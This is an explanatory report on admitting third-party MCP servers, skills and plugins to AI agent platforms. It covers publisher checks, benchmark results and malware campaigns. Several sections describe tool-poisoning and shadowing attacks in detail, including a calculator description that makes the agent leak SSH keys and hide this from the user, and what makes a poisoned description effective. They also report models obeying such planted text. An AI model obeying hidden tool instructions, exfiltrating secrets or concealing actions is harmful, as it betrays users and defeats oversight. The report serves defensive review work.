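# Admitting third-party tools to AI agent platforms: risks and safeguards

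## How AI agents get tools from third parties

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. On its own, a model only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model proposes a list of steps, and the user then has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. An agent can carry out such steps itself by calling tools, which are functions that fetch information or take an action, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. The application that runs the agent and connects it to tools is the host. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and coding agents such as Cursor.

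Many of the services that people want an agent to use belong to companies other than the host's maker, and outside developers write the tools for them. Hosts commonly connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A host uses MCP to request a list of tools from a program called an MCP server, and then to call those tools. When the project that maintains the standard, also called Model Context Protocol, released the July revision, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

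### From tool list to tool call

Suppose a user has connected a mail service and asks for last month's electricity invoice. The host sends the mail server a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. One of them might look like this (an invented example, built from the fields that the protocol provides):

```json
{
  "name": "search_mail",
  "description": "Search the user's mailbox. Use for questions about messages.",
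  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The name identifies the tool only within its own server. Two servers can both offer a tool called `search`, so the host has to distinguish between them. The description is ordinary prose. The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The annotations are labels from the developer, and here they state that the tool only reads. A server can delete files despite that label, so Model Context Protocol (2026) treats all annotations as hints.

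The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The model matches the user's request against the descriptions, picks `search_mail` and fills in the argument, perhaps with "electricity invoice". The model cannot contact the server directly, so the host sends the call as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host adds to the context. The model reads the result and either answers the user or calls another tool.

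Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a call, so a host that runs every call without asking still conforms.

According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture guide, the host keeps the full conversation and each server gets only the information it needs. It is less clear how far this protects the user, because the tool's developer decides which arguments the schema marks as required, and the model will usually try to supply them. A server can also request more information during a call by returning a result of type `input_required`. The host then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached.

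MCP revisions carry dates, and the one of 28 July 2026 was a large one. Before it, a host opened a session with a handshake, and later requests carried the session's identifier. The new revision drops both, so that each request stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it. The motive was mostly scale, but some of the changes matter to anyone who admits tools:

- According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol, a server may no longer offer different tools on different connections. It may still vary the list with the caller's authorisation, and the list may change over time. A reviewer with a test account therefore can't assume that a paying customer gets the same tools.
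- Each tool list now carries a period for which the host may reuse a saved copy (five minutes in the specification's own example).
- Calls over HTTP must carry the tool's name in a header, which lets a company's gateway block one tool without opening the message.

A dishonest server can ignore the rule about connections, and a host that looks at only one reply cannot detect this.

### Local servers, remote servers, skills and plugins

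Third-party tools reach a host in four forms. The form strongly affects what a platform (the host and the company behind it) can find out about a tool.

| Form | Where its code runs | Whose privileges it uses | What the platform can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local MCP server | On the user's machine | The host application's | The package before it runs, then the tool list, calls and results |
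| Remote MCP server | On the developer's infrastructure | Those that the user, or a shared credential, has in the connected service | The tool list, calls and results, but not the code |
| Skill | Wherever the agent runs commands | The agent's | Every file in the folder, but not what a script downloads later |
| Plugin | Wherever its parts run | Those of its parts | The folder, plus whatever each part allows |

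A local server is a program that the user downloads and the host starts. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the host's privileges and that users cannot see the commands it executes. If the host can read the user's private keys, so can the server, unless the host restricts its access.

A remote server's code does not run on the user's machine, so the exposure lies in what the server can access and what it does with the data. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude connects to remote servers from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user works in the desktop application. The server usually acts through OAuth, the authorisation standard behind "sign in and allow access" screens, so it can do what the user allowed in the connected service. Some connectors instead use a fixed key, which gives everyone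 in the organisation who uses the connector that key's access. Outsiders cannot see what the developer's machine does with the data. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* states that only the developer's own hosting environment limits where server-side code may connect.

Skills need no server. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, `SKILL.md`, with a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters and a body of instructions. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). It reads the full instructions once it judges the skill relevant to the task, and opens scripts and reference files only as the instructions call for them. The agent does this with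 the file and command access it already has, so a skill can look like a harmless text document and still use any permission the user has given the agent.

Agents can also get skills that nobody chose. Many hosts scan the project folder the agent is working in, so they may find skills in a newly downloaded code repository. The Agent Skills implementation guide suggests loading those skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

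A plugin packages skills, MCP server settings or both so they can be installed in one step. It adds no new way of running code, but it can combine the other forms of tool. One folder may hold a skill, the settings for a local server and the address of a remote one, so a reviewer has three different things to check.

### Agent Plugins 1.0

Until August 2026, each host had its own plugin layout. Agent Plugins 1.0, which Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published on 6 August, replaces those layouts with a common one. Google joined as a maintainer the same day. A plugin consists of a `plugin.json` file that gives the specification version and the plugin's name, a `skills/` directory, and an `mcp.json` file that lists servers. Anything specific to one host goes into a directory named after that host, which other hosts ignore.

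In *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, Kirschner (2026) writes that the Agent Plugins standard leaves each host to handle installation, updates, permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing (running code where it can reach only what it has been given), and all decisions about trust, including who the publisher is. The specification's rules about file paths keep the host from loading package files from outside the plugin's folder, but they don't confine a server once it is running. The author field is free text, and a host must not reject a plugin merely because the author's email address isn't a real address. One of the specification's examples starts its server with `npx`, which can download a package from the npm registry and run it. A reviewer who has read every file in such a plugin may therefore not have seen the code that will run.

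Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend these omissions by arguing that an editor, a command-line program and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. Dax Raad, who builds developer tools, thinks the standard leaves out too much. In The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*, he calls it "a thin standard" and expects the useful parts to end up in host-specific extensions anyway. That would also make reviewers' work harder. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, Copilot loads hooks, commands and custom agents from its own directory inside a plugin. The same plugin can therefore do more on Copilot than on a host that skips the directory, so approval on one host is weak evidence that it should be approved on another. Conformance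 to the standard is not evidence that a plugin is safe, and the standard's backers don't claim that it is.

### Who can check what

Because hosts are left to decide which tools to trust, much depends on which other parties stand between the developer and the user, and on what each of them can see.

A tool's developer knows the most about it. For a remote server, the developer is usually the only party who can read the code and confirm that it requests no more access than it needs and keeps no data it shouldn't. A platform can ask for assurances on these points but can't verify them directly.

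A registry is a catalogue of tools and their publishers. The official MCP registry holds descriptions of servers and pointers to them, while the code stays on package registries such as npm or on the developer's machines. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. It leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries, so an entry confirms little more than the publisher's control of that name. The registry's maintainers can remove malicious servers by hand.

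A directory is a host company's list of tools that met its conditions. Its entries are often connectors, which link to an outside service, usually through a remote MCP server. The company can require things that a registry doesn't, such as a test account or a reason for each permission. It can also read the tool definitions and test the tools, but it judges remote tools without seeing the code that runs on their servers.

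At every call, the host sees the tool definitions, arguments and results, and it can show them to the user, ask for confirmation or refuse the call. Only the host sees how a tool is used alongside the rest of the session. This matters because, as Model Context Protocol points out, the risk of a mail-search tool depends on what other tools the agent has.

An organisation can decide which tools its people may add. On Anthropic's Team plans, only owners can add a custom connector, and each member then signs in individually. GitHub lets companies restrict plugins to chosen marketplaces and approve servers by address, command or name. Unlike an outside reviewer, the organisation also knows which of its data is sensitive.

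Users see a permission screen when they install a tool and perhaps a prompt before some calls. They can't inspect the tool's code and rarely see its description, but they know what they asked for, so they are often the best judges of whether they wanted a particular action.

### What counts as undesirable behaviour

Undesirable tool behaviour is anything a tool does, through its code or its text, that reads, discloses, changes or triggers more than the user's request and the tool's stated purpose call for. This definition includes unintended behaviour, which makes it more useful than one that covers only attacks.

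A server that copies mail to a stranger is clearly harmful, and so is an honest server with a bug. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists the risk that bugs in legitimate local servers will destroy data beyond recovery, and the user's loss is the same whatever the developer intended. A tool that collects more data than it needs is also harmful, such as a weather tool that requires a full postal address when a city would do. OpenAI tells developers to request only the access they need and to return only the data that the current prompt requires.

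A publisher's intent is mostly invisible when a platform decides whether to admit a tool, and limiting what the tool can reach protects against both bugs and deliberate theft. Intent matters later, when the platform chooses between asking for a fix and banning the publisher. The definition still depends on the tool's stated purpose, and almost any behavior would fit a purpose as vague as "Helps with your email", so a reviewer has to insist on a precise statement before applying the definition.

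### How a tool differs from a software package

Much of this also applies to software packages, the reusable code that programmers download from npm or PyPI, which can carry malware, change owners or break. But a package does its harm when its code runs. Unlike a package's documentation, a tool's description can affect the program that uses it, because that program is a language model that reads the description while deciding what to do.

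Models also can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions planted by others in the material they read. A tool's description can therefore include an instruction about a different tool, and the agent may follow it even if it never calls the tool being described. This attack is called tool poisoning. Attackers can also plant instructions in the results a tool returns, because those enter the model's context too.

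Skills take this furthest because their text consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The Agent Skills guide advises hosts to keep those instructions in place when they trim older parts of a long conversation. This helps because an agent that loses its instructions midway does worse work, but it also preserves any harmful instructions in the skill.

Before admitting a tool, even one with clean code, a reviewer has to read its descriptions, schemas and instructions as suspiciously as they would read code, and reread them whenever they change. The usual precautions for packages are still necessary, because a local server or a skill's script is also software with its own dependencies.

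### The stages of admission

Platforms divide the work differently, and some tools skip most of it. A user who pastes a server's address into Claude as a custom connector goes almost straight to the question of permissions, with no check by Anthropic beforehand. Companies often run their own approval before a tool reaches their staff, repeating some of the early stages with their own data in mind. For a tool that goes the whole way, the order is roughly this:

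1. The developer submits the tool, with its definitions, its code or server address, and a statement of what it is for.
2. The registry or directory establishes who the publisher is.
3. Reviewers compare the tool with the conditions for listing.
4. Scanners and test runs look for malicious or careless behaviour.
5. The host, the organisation and the user settle what the tool may do and which actions need confirmation.
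6. The host confines the tool while it runs.
7. The platform checks changes to the tool against the version it approved.
8. If the tool proves harmful, the platform removes it, and the people it affected revoke its access and repair the damage.

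## How an added tool can cause harm

A reviewer needs a threat model, which is an account of what could go wrong with a tool, what would cause it and where someone could catch it. Sorting threats by cause helps because tools that do the same damage can need different checks. Suppose a mail tool sends a user's contracts to a stranger. The developer may have built the tool to steal them, a bug may let outsiders call the tool, an intruder may have taken over the developer's account, or the agent may have picked the wrong recipient. Reading the code can expose the developer's theft or the bug, but it won't prevent a later account takeover or a wrong recipient.

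| Cause | What the harm looks like | Where someone could first notice it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious developer | Stolen files and passwords, malware, or hidden instructions to the agent | At the publisher check, if the name imitates a known one, then on reading the text and code. With a remote server, perhaps only in use |
| Careless developer | Outsiders call the tool or run commands through it, or a bug destroys data | In scans and test runs before listing |
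| Honest tool, hijacked | A tool with a good record starts stealing data, or returns text that an attacker planted | When its code or definition changes, or at the call that returns the planted text |
| Sound tool, misused by the agent | The wrong file deleted, a message to the wrong person, the same call repeated endlessly | At the call, by the host or the user, and sometimes in test runs where the model misreads the description |

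Careless developers can put users at serious risk, because a server often has access to files, databases and accounts. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 24 validated vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical, and gives that access as one explanation for their severity. The set is small, but *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. The flaw can also be in the user's software. *MCPSecBench* (2025) demonstrates this with mcp-remote, a client program with a bug that let a malicious server run commands on the computer that connected to it.

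An attacker can hijack a legitimate tool by taking over the developer's account, the server or code that the tool depends on. From outside, this looks the same as a rug pull, in which the original developer makes a tool harmful after it has been approved. An attacker can also leave the tool unchanged and plant text where the tool will fetch it, such as in an email or a shared document. *Security and Safety in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious document in a company's knowledge base that leads a model to treat deleting a database as permitted. Reviewing the retrieval tool wouldn't help, because it works as its developer intended.

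An agent can misuse a tool without any attacker being involved. Gaire and colleagues distinguish security threats, which involve an adversary, from safety hazards, where the model misunderstands a tool, supplies wrong parameters, pulls private data into its context or gets stuck in a loop of calls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. A reviewer can reduce some of this risk by insisting on clear descriptions and narrow parameters. For example, if a deletion tool accepts whole folders when it only needs to accept single files, an agent will probably pass it a folder eventually.

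The causes also combine. In tool poisoning, a malicious developer gets the agent to misuse tools that are perfectly sound.

### Tool poisoning and the calculator example

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it with a calculator tool called `add`. The tool took two numbers and returned their sum, but it also took a third, text argument called `sidenote`. Invariant Labs ran it in the coding agent Cursor in April 2025.

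Cursor asked the user for permission to run the tool and showed a short summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the full input.

The model also read the text below the line about adding numbers. That text instructed it to read two files first and pass their contents as `sidenote`, and warned that the tool would not work otherwise. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically holds credentials for those servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can let anyone who has it log in to other machines. The description also instructed the model to fill its answer with an explanation of how addition works and not mention the files.

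The model complied and sent the contents of both files off the machine in the `sidenote` argument of a call that the user had approved. The function's code only returned `a + b`, but whoever runs a server can read every argument that reaches it. A scanner that checked only the code would have found nothing malicious.

The schema did contain one clue, a free-text argument that a calculator doesn't need. The attack also depended on the agent's existing access. In a host that couldn't read local files, the same description could have exposed only what was in the conversation.

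### Harm from a tool that the agent never calls

In a second experiment, the calculator caused harm without being run. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the calculator. The calculator's description claimed that, because of a technical problem, all email had to go to a particular address or the application would crash and lose data. When the user asked the agent to email a specific recipient, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead.

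A calculator tool's description can change how an agent uses a mail tool from another server, because all connected tools share the model's context and nothing in the protocol stops one server's text from containing instructions for another server's tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The mail tool's developer has made no mistake and can't prevent it. The agent never calls the calculator, so no approval prompt for it appears, and the log contains only a single call to the trusted mail tool. Denying every call to a suspicious tool therefore doesn't protect the user. The host has to remove the tool's description from the model's context.

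Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a benchmark around tools that the agent never runs. In every test case, a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action. They tried three kinds of description and averaged the results over all the models they tested:

- A decoy tool matches the user's request, but its description sends the agent to another tool first. A request for the time leads to a call that reads a private key. This worked in 36.7% of cases.
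- A tool that looks like a background process sets a rule for other actions, such as reading the key before any file operation. This worked in 26.7%.
- A rule changes the parameters of a call that the user did ask for, as in the email example. This worked in 46.7%.

Changed parameters are probably the hardest for a model to notice, because the call itself is the one the user wanted.

According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned tool description contains a condition that triggers the action, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. They also moved planted instructions into tool descriptions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places its attacks in tool results. On one Qwen model, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for descriptions written for the purpose. The model mostly ignored the transplanted instructions because they had no trigger.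 Wording such as "before any file operation" is therefore worth questioning during review, particularly when it mentions a tool from another server, but it isn't proof of an attack, since legitimate descriptions also refer to other tools.

### Harmful code

A tool's code can cause harm even when its description looks harmless. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classifies harmful code by whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. It lists 13 behaviours chosen for their relevance to agents, and is not meant as a full catalogue of malware.

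Attacks on confidentiality disclose information. A tool might read a local file containing the agent's memory or the user's credentials and send it to the attacker. Attacks on integrity corrupt what the agent relies on, for example by inserting false records into its memory or knowledge base, so that later answers are wrong. Attacks on availability stop the agent from working or slow it down. A tool might encrypt files that the agent needs, or it might respond slowly, like one tool in the study that took more than a minute to answer.

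Harmful code running on the user's machine can access the same files as the agent, but it usually can't see the conversation. An attacker can also put malicious instructions in a tool's description, which doesn't itself give them access to anything but can influence how the agent uses every tool it has.

To find out how easily attackers could produce such code, Hu and colleagues had language models write it and ran each result to check that it did the intended damage. The models, including some with their safety training intact, produced working tools for all 13 behaviours. Commercial models cost about one to three cents per working tool. The researchers also inserted harmful functions into 5,727 real tools. They ran 130 of these by hand, and every one still did its advertised job, so a user trying one out would have noticed nothing wrong.

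A clean scan is weak evidence that a tool's code is safe. In a test of six detectors, VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, missed all 1,300 of the standalone malicious tools. Flagging a tool whenever any of the six detectors raised an alarm worked better, but it still missed 76% of the standalone tools that encrypted files, and it flagged more than half of the harmless code repositories in every category. The malicious tools were laboratory samples written to short specifications, so the rates may differ for tools made by real attackers.

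### How often agents follow poisoned descriptions

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent carries out the planted action. What counts as carrying it out varies a lot between studies.

MCPTox was the first large benchmark of this attack, with 1,348 test cases that use 353 tools from 45 real servers. Wang and colleagues tested 20 model settings in 2025. They counted a trial as a success when the model issued the harmful call, whether or not the call would have gone through. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

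*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter benchmark, MCP-TDP, with 32 cases in six categories, such as running commands, leaking sensitive information and bypassing permissions. The agent worked in a sealed container with legitimate and poisoned tools, and the user's request was always harmless. After each run, the researchers inspected the container for evidence such as a changed file or a record of data leaving. They ran every case five times on each of eight models.

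| Model | Attack success rate | User's own request completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| QWQ 32B | 81.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3% | 98.0% |

The last column shows that the agent nearly always did what users had asked, even while doing the attacker's work, so users may not notice the attack.

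The attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on average when the researchers altered the description of a tool already in the environment, compared with 82.8% when they added a new tool. This matters for hijacked tools because they are already familiar. A filter meant to catch malicious prompts lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 84.4% and left Gemini's slightly higher than before. More encouragingly, some agents, mostly DeepSeek and Claude models, detected the damage afterwards and tried to undo it. Such attempts might restore a deleted file but can't undo the theft of a key.

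MCP-TDP is a 2026 benchmark of models from 2024 and 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to current agents. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) provides better evidence. In July 2026, the researchers ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through eleven agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's plain programming interface. Most of the 9,720 combinations of model, scenario and framework produced a usable result. The agents had working tools for reading files and sending web requests, and the researchers' server recorded whatever reached it.

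The attacks' overall success rate was 22.9%, but the rate varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of trials with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. In four of the ten trials where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Shaikh and Montaruli also report how far each successful attack got. In 255 of the 2,113 successes (about 3% of all valid trials), the planted secret verifiably reached the researchers' server. The rate would probably be higher in real attacks. In about half of the successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call for the experiment. A real attacker's tool could have kept whatever the call contained.

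None of the frameworks checked descriptions for planted instructions, and nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates within three percentage points of each other. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, all of which rejected them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was not the place for validation, and Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Anyone who builds a host from these libraries therefore has to add the checks. The trials don't cover finished products such as ChatGPT, which may have their own checks.

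The rates in these studies are not closely comparable. DeepSeek R1 followed the planted instructions in 70.9% of MCPTox cases, 90.0% of MCP-TDP runs and 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials, but the studies used different attacks and may have tested different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how often each model completed the same tasks without poisoning, so a low rate in their trials may mean that a model resisted the instructions or that it made few tool calls in that set-up.

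Even if the best result, 0.4%, carried over to real use, about 40 of every 10,000 people who each faced one such attack would be compromised.

### Are more capable models more susceptible?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible to the attack, because it exploits their skill at following instructions. Liu, Tang and colleagues call this the "Paradox of Capability". If this held generally, hosts would become less safe as they adopted more capable models.

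More capable models can be more vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions, because many of these attacks take several steps that a weak model may fail to complete. In MCPTox, Qwen3-32B followed the planted instructions in 23.7% of cases with its reasoning mode off and in 58.5% with it on. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which used software to search for effective poisoned descriptions, reports that larger Qwen3 models were more vulnerable, mainly because the smaller ones more often ignored the poisoned text.

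The evidence for a general rule is much weaker, even in the two studies that proposed it. With reasoning on, the four Qwen3 models in MCPTox did not show a steady rise with size, scoring 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6% in order of size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the smallest of them, with 34.3%. In MCP-TDP, GPT-4o was the most vulnerable model, although DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are newer.

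The 2026 results count against the rule more directly. In Shaikh and Montaruli's trials, Anthropic's newer models all gave way less than 2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But Mistral Large 3 gave way 43.7% of the time, more than its predecessor (21.6%) or a much smaller Mistral model (34.3%). The most plausible explanation, which Shaikh and Montaruli also favour, is that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into training for it. Capability seems to matter mainly for weak models, which may be unable to carry out the attack.

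It is unclear how well the newer models resist unfamiliar attacks, because the scenarios came from published techniques and the models' training data may have included similar ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studied tools that web pages offer to agents, suggests that progress is uneven. Misleading descriptions mostly worked less well on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. A platform can reasonably treat the choice of model as a security decision, but no model's resistance justifies skipping the review of tool descriptions.

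### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented wave of malicious tools so far appeared on ClawHub, a community marketplace of skills for the agent OpenClaw. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026).

Most of the malicious tools looked professional. They had names suggesting cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summaries or automatic updates, and 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line program. Their instructions included a "Prerequisites" section with a step to install another program first. Windows users were given a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. Mac users were given a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded a program that matched Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent by the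 month to steal saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys.

The malware itself wasn't in the skill's folder, so a reviewer who checked only the files would have missed it. The remaining six skills used other methods. Two hid a backdoor inside a working search function, where it ran during normal use. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

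*MalSkillBench* (2026) points to the same pattern, with 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub using a fake prerequisite. Most real attacks on record are thus ordinary malware delivered in a new way, whereas much of the laboratory research concerns subtler manipulation of the model. This may be because attackers have little reason to write a clever description as long as people, or their agents, will install a program because a skill requires it.

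### How common harmful tools are

In published counts, the share of harmful tools ranges from under 1% to more than a quarter. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the counts include.

Several counts concern ClawHub or OpenClaw. Koi updated its figure as the marketplace grew. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites an early estimate by Bitdefender, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites one by Cisco. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers two sites that index skills from public GitHub repositories. For servers, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code behind the official MCP registry in August 2026 and summarised two earlier surveys.

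| Count | What it covers | What it calls harmful | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 ClawHub skills | Malicious | 824 (under 8%) |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks | Malicious | About 17% |
| Cisco | ClawHub, March 2026 | Malicious, from one campaign | Over 800 (roughly 20%) |
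| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 indexed skills | Malicious, confirmed by running them | 157 (0.16%) |
| Earlier study cited by Liu, Chen and colleagues | Skills | Risky | 26.1% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | Serious weakness, corrected for false alarms | About 7.6% |
| Earlier survey cited by Kraishan | 1,899 servers | Vulnerable | 7.2% |
| Earlier survey cited by Kraishan | 67,057 registry entries | Vulnerable | 833 (1.2%) |

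A malicious tool is one whose developer meant harm. A vulnerable tool has a flaw that someone else could exploit, though its developer may be honest. A risky tool contains a pattern that could indicate malice or a vulnerability, but could also be harmless. For example, code that reads a stored password might steal it or use it to log in.

The work of Liu, Chen and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. They first searched the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 27 of the skills the search had flagged. A platform that rejected all 4,287 would mostly have turned away honest developers.

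The count of 157 is nevertheless a minimum. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill designed to wait longer could have escaped detection, and the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. Checking by hand is also slow. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, partly because its authors didn't have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

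The percentages also depend on how many skills are counted in total. Cisco and Koi found similar numbers of malicious skills, but Cisco's 20% implies a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, far fewer than the 10,700 Koi had already counted in February. One attacker with a script can also change the percentages overnight. A single campaign supplied nearly all of the first 341 malicious skills Koi found, and a single actor made 54.1% of those that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. None of these figures is weighted by downloads, so they don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill.

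The server surveys mostly measure careless coding. Kraishan's scan flagged a serious weakness in 11.14% of servers, usually code that let anyone on the network call the server without authentication. He checked a sample of the findings by hand and found that 56% were correct, but only 17% of those for command injection. His corrected figure for servers with a serious weakness is 7.6%. He ran none of the servers, so this figure estimates flaws in code, not successful attacks.

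All of these counts come from registries, marketplaces and indexes that accept tools from anyone with little review. Liu, Chen and colleagues deliberately left out official curated collections. The figures describe what reaches a platform that admits nearly everything, and don't measure the rate of harmful tools in a host company's reviewed directory.

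## Checking who publishes a tool

Before anyone reads a new tool's code, a platform can check whether its publisher controls the account or domain that the tool's name refers to. A program can do this in seconds, and the official MCP registry requires it of every publisher.

### Names in the official MCP registry

Each server's name in the registry has two parts, separated by a slash. The first part, the namespace, identifies the publisher. According to Model Context Protocol, the way a developer logs in determines which namespace they get.

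The simpler way is through GitHub. A developer with the account `alice` runs the registry's publishing program, opens a link and types in the code the program displays. GitHub confirms the login, and she can then publish under names such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. To publish under an organisation's name, she must be one of its Owners. The registry used to let any member publish or overwrite servers in the organisation's name.

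A company that wants its own domain in the name has to prove that it controls the domain:

1. The developer generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. They put the public key in the domain's DNS records, the public settings that tell other computers where to find the domain's services. Alternatively, they put it in a file at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth` on the domain's website.
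3. The publishing program signs the current time with the private key and sends the signature to the registry.
4. The registry looks up the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the developer can publish under names that begin with the reversed domain, such as `com.example/weather`.

Putting a key in a domain's DNS records usually takes access to the company's account with its domain provider, while anyone who can write to the right path on the website can post the key file there. The registry also tries every valid key it finds in the DNS records, so a former employee who kept an old private key can still publish in the company's name until someone deletes the matching record.

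### What OpenAI and Anthropic add

To list a plugin in OpenAI's directory, a developer must first complete individual or business verification, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. The directory then displays the verified name beside the plugin. If the plugin connects to an MCP server, the developer must also pass a domain challenge by serving the exact token shown on OpenAI's submission page from `/.well-known/openai-apps-challenge` on the server's hostname or an eligible parent domain. The developer can't change the server's address afterwards without contacting OpenAI support.

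The challenge is part of connecting a server, so a plugin that contains only skills doesn't go through it. The displayed name is the only evidence of who published such a plugin.

Anthropic's directory requires a server to call interfaces that belong to its developer or that it legitimately proxies, meaning it has the right to pass requests on to another company's service. Of these checks, only this one concerns the relationship between the publisher and the service the tool claims to reach. It is also the hardest to enforce, because Anthropic can't watch the calls that a remote server makes.

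| Check | What a pass establishes | Who else could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP registry, GitHub login | The publisher could log in to the account | Someone who steals the login, or registers the username after its owner gives it up |
| MCP registry, DNS record | The publisher held the private key that matched a public key in the domain's records | Someone who breaks into the domain's settings, or buys the domain after it lapses |
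| MCP registry, file on website | The publisher held the private key that matched a public key on the website | Anyone who can write to that path |
| OpenAI, domain challenge | The publisher could place a file on the server's host or a parent domain | Anyone who can write to that path |
| OpenAI, verified identity | A person or business of that name completed verification | An intruder in the publisher's OpenAI account who has permission to submit |
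| Anthropic, interface rule | The developer has satisfied Anthropic that it may use the service | A developer who misdescribes what the server calls |

The technical checks show that a publisher controlled an account or domain at one moment. A thief can pass them all, and so can an honest developer whose server lets strangers run commands. Model Context Protocol describes its namespace system as providing "trust and accountability". It provides accountability more than trust, because a verified name gives a platform someone to contact or ban. Even accountability is limited when the name is a GitHub account that took a few minutes to create.

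### Lookalike names

An attacker who registers a name that resembles a trusted one will pass every proof of control, because the attacker controls the lookalike name.

In 2026, a campaign called FakeGit used about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of them posing as skills or MCP servers, according to Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that the attackers copied real projects and attached ZIP files with malware that steals passwords and active login sessions. One account's username differed by a single character from a known developer's. Its owner copied the developer's profile and then published a malicious MCP server. The official registry's GitHub login would have accepted that account.

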